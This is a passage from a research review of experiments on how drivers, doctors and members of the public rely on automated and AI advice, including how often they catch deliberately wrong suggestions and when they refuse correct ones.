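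The trust drivers built up over half an hour of smooth driving may have outweighed what they had read or heard about the car's limits. Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably undo that trust either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. A driver who has learned that the car can drift out of its lane may not expect it to fail to avoid a bag.

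Some details complicate this explanation. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Inattention therefore probably contributed to some crashes, even with the reminders on. No group drove the car manually towards the same obstacle, so nobody knows how many drivers would have hit it anyway. Some participants also remarked that hitting the target on a test track would probably not have been dangerous.

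*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare manual drivers with drivers supervising a car that controlled its own steering and speed. When a hazard developed, supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, and left less time before a potential collision. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon the drivers first looked at a hazard, and thought it might be due to chance, so the delay seems to have arisen mainly between looking and acting.

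### Looking without noticing

A driver who is looking at a danger must at least notice it and decide that it calls for action before responding. The Volvo drivers' accounts suggest that some of them failed to notice the danger. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, and another was unsure. The video showed that all eleven had their eyes on the road ahead when the obstacle was in view.

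*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is on something else. Parasuraman and Manzey included it in their account of automation bias, citing eye-tracking evidence that operators can look directly at information and still miss what it means. On this view, a record of where an operator looked can show that she had the opportunity to catch an error, but not that she could recognise it.

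Victor and colleagues mention inattentional blindness as an alternative to their own explanation, and their data do not entirely rule it out. Video of a driver's face shows that he was looking down the road, but not that he looked at a bag lying there. Drivers' own reports of what they noticed are also unreliable. In the first experiment, two of the six drivers who steered away from the obstacle did not know that they had done so. The pilots with phantom memories made the opposite error and remembered evidence they never had.

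The two explanations call for different remedies. If drivers do not notice the bag, a brighter warning or a better view might help. If they notice it but expect the car to steer, a better view will not change that expectation, and the designer has to make clear at that moment that the car will not act. Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, when the same error can have several, and because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of them.

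### What changes as the machine does more

Other experiments have varied how much of the job the machine does, rather than how reliable it is or whether people have one at all. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of these in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of earlier results, and ranked the systems within each experiment by *degree of automation*.

The ranking follows the stages of a decision. Hospital software might first flag an abnormal test result, then combine several results into a diagnosis, then recommend a drug, and finally set an infusion pump to deliver it. A system counts as more automated if it takes over a later stage or leaves the person less say within a stage. For example, offering a doctor a list of drugs is a lower degree of automation than choosing a drug and letting her veto it.

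For each experiment, Onnasch and her colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation is 1 if every step up in automation comes with a rise in the outcome, −1 if every step comes with a fall, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The average correlation was 0.51 for performance on the main task when the machine worked properly and −0.34 for performance after it broke down. Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on, also got worse with more automation (−0.29). Operators reported somewhat less workload (−0.24), but that result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

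They called the pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall farther. More automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, as the prescribing program does when it recommends a drug and a dose. If the program only gathered the patient's allergies and test results, the doctor would probably understand the case better when it failed, but she would get less help from it when it worked.

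Only nine of the 18 experiments contributed to the average for performance after a breakdown. In five of them, that performance got worse as automation increased. It stayed level or nearly level in three and improved in one. A rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of a change, so a slight but consistent decline can produce the same correlation as a large one.

"Breakdown" also has a narrow meaning here. The machine stopped helping altogether and the operator had to do its job by hand, as in Bainbridge's account of taking over a process after monitoring it for a long time. The doctor's program, however, keeps running and suggests penicillin in the same confident format as its last hundred suggestions. An operator could be good at taking over from a machine that has obviously stopped but poor at noticing one that has gone wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence about catch rates.

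Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict what will happen in a complex workplace. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather develop design principles from observations of complex settings. They were replying to David Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation, who was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Onnasch and her colleagues had also described the earlier findings as mixed, which was one reason for combining them.

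The objection is a good reason not to use the averages to decide how much to automate a particular control room, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that designers should expect a trade-off and test for it. A hospital cannot predict from a correlation of −0.34 how its doctors will cope when the program fails, but the correlation is a reason to find out before depending on the program.

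The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (19 on roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. All compared manual driving with systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. Drivers using these systems were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone. Mental workload did not differ significantly.

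Vasta and Biondi could not show that workload fell on average, as would be expected if drivers look away because supervising is easy and leaves them with attention to spare. Supervising a car may be tiring in its own way, as one of the studies they cite suggested, or drivers may fill the spare capacity with other activities until they are as busy as before. The measures may also explain the result, since the meta-analysis pooled questionnaires, reaction times and bodily signs such as heart rate, which often give conflicting results. The result on looking away is more secure, and it is what one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's account. But looking away only creates an opportunity to miss something, and the Volvo experiments show that drivers can also miss things while their eyes are on the road.

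### From the simulator to the road and the cockpit

Simulators are most useful for showing cause and effect. Skitka and colleagues gave the aid to one group and withheld it from another, so they could attribute the difference in performance to the aid. Researchers can rarely do this with records of real flights, because airlines do not install equipment at random and pilots choose when to use it.

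The actual percentages apply much less well outside the simulator, because experimenters plant errors far more often than errors occur in real use. Skitka's participants received six wrong instructions in a session of 100 events. The Volvo drivers met their obstacle after about 35 kilometres, while Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million kilometres of driving. The comparison is loose, since drivers avoid most hazards and few crashes are that serious, but the two distances differ by a factor of about a million. Operators tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so catch rates in a simulator are likely to be higher than in real use.

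Other features of these experiments could instead exaggerate overreliance. Participants know that nobody will die, and they might watch more carefully on a motorway with their children in the back. They have usually had minutes or hours with the machine, whereas an airline pilot may have years to learn its weaknesses. Some may also assume that the experimenters have made everything safe, as a few of the Volvo drivers did with two test leaders in the car.

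The experiments alone cannot establish which of these influences is stronger. On the test track, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, but they were under observation and faced a single failure by an unfamiliar car, half an hour after they first sat in it. The rate could be higher or lower among owners who have driven such a car to work every day for a year.

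## Clinical experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Unlike Volvo's test drivers, doctors have trained for years to make the decisions that the machine advises on. To test whether this expertise protects them from overreliance, researchers give doctors cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early experiments in 2012 and proposed counting *negative consultations*, in which a doctor gives the right answer alone, then changes it to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. The count leaves out mistakes the doctor would have made anyway, so it comes closer to measuring the machine's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results as rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields.

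In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues showed that an average can hide this kind of harm. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without a computer aid that marked suspicious areas. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the aid raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of the harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The exact size of the larger effect is unreliable because it is based on only six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers used the same data to form the groups and measure the effect.

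Dratsch and colleagues reported much larger effects in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the most experienced in 45.5%.

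These last three figures are low catch rates, but they don't show how much of the failure the AI caused, because they are compared with readings under correct advice, not with unaided readings. The groups were also small, averaging nine radiologists each. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classifies simulated reading experiments of this kind as a signal that needs confirmation.

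### Doctors trained to question the model

An obvious response to such results is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

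Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or use their ordinary reference sources instead. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

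Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20 in the preprint. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The 14-point figure understates the effect of a single error because it averages over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, the drop on each was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

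After 20 hours of training, these doctors could still be misled by a model's mistakes. It is unknown whether the training made them any safer, because every participant had taken it. It is also unknown whether most other remedies reduce this risk, including the behavioural nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on 72 AI-trained doctors.

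### Would a colleague have misled them as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that bad information from a colleague would have the same effect. The doctors might have scored just as badly if a respected specialist had suggested the same wrong diagnoses. In that case, the trial would be evidence only that doctors can be persuaded, whether by a person or a machine.

Qazi's design can't resolve the objection. It can't even measure how much harm the wrong advice did, because the comparison group had correct advice instead of none. Suppose that doctors would score 80% alone, 85% with correct advice and 71% with wrong advice. The two advised groups would differ by 14 points, but only nine of those would be harm from the wrong advice. The other five would be the benefit of correct advice, which the group given wrong advice missed. Adding a group with no access to the model would separate the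 two effects.

To compare the effect of advice from an AI with that of advice from a colleague, researchers would have to give other doctors exactly the same text and tell them that a colleague wrote it. They would need four advised groups, given right or wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a colleague, as well as the unadvised group. If wrong advice lowered performance by 14 points under either label, the AI label would have made no difference. If it lowered performance by 14 points when attributed to the AI and six when attributed to a colleague, the other eight points would be due to the belief that the advice came from an AI. The groups with correct advice are needed to detect doctors who simply discount what colleagues say, since they would be less harmed by wrong advice but would also benefit less from right advice.

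*Do as AI say* (2021) describes a similar experiment. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, and the radiologists thought less of advice they believed came from an AI. This supports Zwaan and her co-authors. But the physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* rated AI advice above human advice, and Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite recent work in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions more than human advice did. The effect of the label may well depend on the task and on what doctors have recently heard about AI, which experiments from 2021 don't capture well.

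The objection that doctors might have believed a colleague too is a good one against the term "automation bias", but it is weaker against the finding of overreliance, because doctors can rely too much on a model even if they would have trusted a colleague just as much. A model's mistake can also affect more patients, since a hospital may show it to every doctor who sees a similar case, while a colleague's mistaken opinion usually affects one patient.

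### Doctors who answer before they see the advice

Some experiments record doctors' own answers before showing them the AI's, so researchers can see directly which doctors changed their minds. In one, Rosbach's team asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's predictions. They worked on half the images under time pressure.

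The AI improved the estimates overall, but it also led to negative consultations at a rate of about 7%, within the range of the early studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to people relying more on the AI when they were rushed. In their statistical model, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's earlier judgement.

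Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. People who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes be close the first time and far off the second, even without an AI. A control group that did the second round unaided would have shown how often that happens.

The intensive-care experiment by Festor's team looks much more like hospital work. Thirty-eight doctors entered a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a live monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI and said whether she would stop the AI if it were about to give them automatically. For two patients, the researchers had made the AI's doses dangerously high or low.

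The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts cases where a doctor let the recommendation stand but wanted a senior colleague's opinion. In a real ward, that opinion would often have prevented the error. But doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so not every request was a response to the AI's mistake.

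The doctors' 83% catch rate was far higher than the mammogram readers', and several features of the experiment help to explain it. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated how often doctors would step in. The doctors were not in a hurry, and they had just chosen their own dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out against it. They also had to say each time whether they would stop the machine, which itself prompted them to look for a reason to do so.

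Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the participants, give some idea of how the doctors caught the errors. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not go back to the chart or the monitor any more than usual. They apparently judged the dose against what they already knew. That works when the dose is absurd, but it would not help the hospital doctor whose program suggests an ordinary dose of penicillin, because the evidence against it is in a letter she has to open.

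For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then followed a script, trying up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, reversed their decision to stop the machine.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. These refusals were not necessarily errors, since a doctor who refuses one safe dose may give another, but refusing so often would still cause trouble outside the experiment. If one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe, and doctors behaved as they did in the mock ward, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 unsafe ones and 2,871 safe ones, so about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

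### Good advice that doctors refuse

In the largest of these experiments, doctors mostly stuck to their own opinions. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists in Germany with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and could change each rating after seeing an AI's. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the AI was right about 80% of the time. It was wrong on five pictures, which the researchers had picked at random.

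| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

Dermatologists whose first answer was right kept it in 86% of cases when the AI gave wrong advice, but those whose first answer was wrong accepted the AI's correction in only 10%. They gave up 82 right answers because of the AI's advice and kept 1,245 wrong answers that it would have corrected. The AI alone would have been right in 79% of cases. The dermatologists were right in 65% with its help, barely more than the roughly 63% they managed without it.

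The 82 negative consultations in the table are 1.5% of all cases, but 14% of the cases where one was possible. Rates from different studies can therefore look contradictory just because the researchers divided by different totals.

Despite their independence, the dermatologists had a poor catch rate. They ended with the right answer in 490 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, or 44%. In 543 of the 625 misses, the dermatologist had already given a wrong answer before seeing the advice, and only 82 came from the AI's influence. Training these doctors to distrust the AI completely could therefore have raised their catch rate only to 51%.

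The scoring makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were, because the researchers counted any answer in the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" on the AI's advice got no credit for it. However, the average movement was small, about a tenth of the distance to the AI's rating.

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, tested 223 doctors and nurses on photographs of wounds. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite this study as showing that wrong AI advice reduced participants' accuracy well below its unaided level. Küper's study also had 223 participants, so the two are easy to confuse.

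In the wound study, correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten. Liu's team and Kücking's both describe this as making a correct decision ten times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. A rise from a 50% to a 91% chance of being right multiplies the odds by ten. The advice still had a strong influence, improving decisions when it was correct and worsening them when it was wrong, so the overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear.

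Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model that nobody has tampered with. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with their usual resources, or with those resources and GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

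Overreliance would have produced the opposite result, because doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored about as well as it did. The doctors may have distrusted its correct suggestions or never received them. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave the model each case in full, whereas the doctors asked it whatever they liked. The model's score also comes from only three runs through six cases.

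Goh's team collected its data in late 2023, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI. Training may therefore help doctors use correct advice without protecting them much from wrong advice, which would fit both these results and Qazi's.

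Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) state the contrary view in the title of their preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. This is clearly true of the German dermatologists, but it isn't true in general. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found the opposite among 59 nurses and nine physicians, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 16% of the right ones. The participants had not given their own answers first, and nurses don't usually make diagnoses, so many may have had little basis for questioning the AI's opinion.

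Choudhury's participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones, much as Skitka's students followed an aid that they underrated. Bad advice does not always produce doubt, however. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners judging skin lesions, wrong AI advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised the doctors' confidence by nearly six.

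### What experience changes

Most of these experiments suggest that experienced doctors are harder to mislead. The most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

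Experts may be better at telling good advice from bad, or they may simply be less willing to take advice. Dratsch's results suggest better judgement, because the experienced radiologists rejected more wrong suggestions without doing any worse when the suggestion was right. Küper's results suggest less willingness, because the more experienced dermatologists were less likely to give in to the AI when it was wrong, and also less likely to accept its correction when they were wrong. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained no more from the AI overall than those with less.

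The distinction matters to a hospital deciding who should supervise a program. A senior doctor who can tell good suggestions from bad is a useful reviewer, while one who distrusts them all will catch some errors but introduce others by rejecting good suggestions. Both doctors would appear equally capable in a test that contains only wrong advice.

Junior doctors may make up for inexperience by asking for help. In the mock intensive-care ward, they stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as their seniors did. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, which is no real difference. This protection works only if a senior colleague is available and does not mind the interruptions.

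In Povyakalo's reanalysis, the computer aid made the best readers worse at detecting the cancers that were hardest to see, so skill does not guarantee protection against a harmful aid. One possible reason is that less skilled readers would have missed these cancers even without the aid, while the best readers could have found them.

### Why the rates do not carry over to a clinic

In these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than any hospital should accept from a working system, and the researchers defined success differently from one experiment to the next.

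| Experiment | Wrong advice | What participants did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | Gave the right answer in 20% to 46% of cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6, in one group | Scored 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | Stopped 83% |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | Gave the right answer in 44% of cases |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | Rejected 50% |

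Researchers choose how much of the advice is wrong, and that choice can determine whether the AI appears to help. In Küper's experiment, right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about three percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about seven. With 21% of the advice wrong, accuracy rose by one point overall. If 52% had been wrong, as in Choudhury's experiment, and right and wrong advice had each had the same effect as before, the AI would have lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by about two points. The gains and losses would cancel out with roughly 31% of the advice wrong.

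However, they would probably have reacted differently, because the share of errors people catch tends to change with how common errors are. As with the simulator results, catch rates in a clinic could therefore be lower than these. Total harm could also be lower, because there would be far fewer errors to catch.

The cases differ from real ones in ways that may skew the results in either direction. Most are *vignettes*, short written descriptions or single images with everything relevant on one page. A doctor reading one can't examine the patient, call the previous hospital or wait a day to see whether the fever goes down, any of which might expose a wrong suggestion. But she also doesn't have to search hundreds of pages of notes for the evidence while other patients wait. Even in the mock ward, with its mannequin and alarms, Festor's team could not reproduce the competing demands of a real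 unit.

As in the simulators, nobody could be hurt in these experiments, and a doctor might take more care over a real prescription than over the fifth skin lesion in an unpaid online survey. *Do as AI say* lists this as a limitation, because a web-based test captures the risk in a decision poorly. On the other hand, Festor's doctors were told that nobody had tested the AI on real patients, which gave them a reason for suspicion that they would not get from a hospital's sales brochure.

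The errors are artificial too. Researchers wrote them, or chose at random which answers to reverse, whereas a real model's errors cluster where its data were thin or the case was unusual. Doctors may also find these cases hard, so a random error may be easier to catch than a natural one. Screening programmes that already use AI on real patients avoid this problem, but they rarely show what the reader would have decided alone.

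Nevertheless, Qazi's trial used random assignment and Küper's recorded answers before and after advice, so it is hard to doubt that wrong advice turns some right diagnoses into wrong ones, even among specialists and doctors trained to expect wrong advice. How often this happened varied so much with the task, the error and the order of events that no single figure can describe how often doctors catch wrong advice.

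## Experiments outside medicine and what the pooled results show

The doctors in the clinical experiments could use their professional knowledge to judge the machine's advice. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have less relevant knowledge, and they may not know how often the chatbot is wrong. Researchers have tested such people with logic puzzles, film trivia and pictures of aircraft. Many readily followed bad advice, and some ignored good advice.

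### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on any question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer about half of the questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

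People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it had the right answer and about 32% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. They were more confident in their answers than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong half the time.

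Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded what people answered, not how closely they examined the advice. Someone who studied the chatbot's wrong answer and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Many people would have chosen the tempting answer without help, so the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, and the fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure.

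Each puzzle contains everything needed to find the right answer, so participants who followed the chatbot's wrong advice were overrelying on it. Access to the chatbot still helped on average. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, counting both right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people working alone. If right and wrong advice kept the same effects, the chatbot would have to be wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles before access reduced the share that people solved.

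### Answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having an AI makes people less likely to decline to answer hard questions. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

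When no money was at stake, participants without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Participants with the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

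In one of the experiments without payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87%. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points came from fewer people saying "I don't know" and 17 from fewer people giving the right answer. The drop in right answers is the clearer evidence of overreliance, because some of the people who answered wrongly with the AI would have known the answer without it. The drop in "I don't know" answers also matters, because a doctor who no longer feels unsure has no reason to ask for a second opinion, which is how junior doctors in the mock intensive-care ward made up for their inexperience.

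Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the change cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. If they assumed the AI was right about three times in four, we would expect roughly what the study found, a confidence of 76 and very few refusals. That assumption would not have been foolish, since the researchers found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, and the hardest question was the only one they all got wrong. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

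The researchers also contrast their results with earlier work on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. But none of the five experiments included a human adviser for comparison, and neither did Qazi's trial with doctors. The paper had not yet been peer-reviewed when IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, interviewed Capraro about it.

### When people refuse good advice

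Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Shaw and Nave summarise the 2019 work as showing that people given structured tasks often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

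Aversion is hard to measure because people reject correct advice for several reasons. They may distrust algorithms, feel sure of their own answer, or discount advice from any source. Only the first is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and researchers again need a comparison with human advice to isolate it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) made that comparison in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their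 answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

In both samples, participants changed their answers slightly more often when the advice came from the AI than when it came from the analyst, but chance could explain the gap. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description had no such effect on the young members of the public.

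Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups:

| Share of trials | Followed wrong AI advice | Did not switch to right AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | 44.4% |

The figures for aversion are probably far too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, these should be about half of the trials with AI advice. But 236 cadets, each shown five of the easier aircraft and given AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. The public's total also matches the number of all trials with AI advice. The "aversion" figure therefore seems to include many participants who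 gave the right answer, received AI advice that agreed with it, and sensibly kept it. If so, the experiment does not establish that aversion was the more common error.

The difference between cadets and the public remains despite this problem. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The gap is probably larger among people who started with the right answer. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, the cadets abandoned roughly one in nine of their right answers after wrong advice, and the public one in three.

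West Point's training may have made the cadets better judges of advice, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The analysis found no relationship between knowing more about AI and following wrong advice less often, which counts against AI knowledge as the explanation.

An average can also hide people who follow advice selectively. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on advice to public officials. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other information cast doubt on the advice. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took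 part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

Selective reliance of this kind undermines the common argument that a human in the loop will correct the machine's prejudices. A reviewer who shares a prejudice will tend to approve the outputs that express it and question the ones that don't. Her overall rate of agreement with the machine could still look reasonable.

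### What tips people one way or the other

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it, but more experience is not always safer. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to algorithm aversion. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Kahn and colleagues' own analysis found no effect of AI knowledge, possibly because it tested for a steady rise or fall. A short introductory course could conceivably move people from distrust to overreliance.

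Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took more work, and those with favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. One would expect the result on effort if people weigh the effort of intervening against what they personally stand to lose. It also means that a designer can lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch without changing the model, by requiring one click to accept an annotation and five to correct it.

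Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. This result is harder to interpret because they measured trust after the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot may have led people to rate it more highly.

Financial incentives help somewhat. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and did neither for "I don't know". Paid participants who could ask for advice asked for it less often. Those with access to the AI were right 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% without payment. But they still said "I don't know" far too rarely. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment rule before every question, participants with the AI said it 8% of the time and were wrong about 76% of the time. On those averages, the rule would cost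 them 36 cents over six questions, compared with about three cents for participants without the AI and nothing for someone who always answered "I don't know".

Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback, telling participants after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, and the share of right advice they followed rose from 88% to 92%, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. That looks like a better result than Marcoccia's team got from payment alone, perhaps because of the feedback, or because trying harder can help people solve a puzzle but not work out the colour of a uniform.

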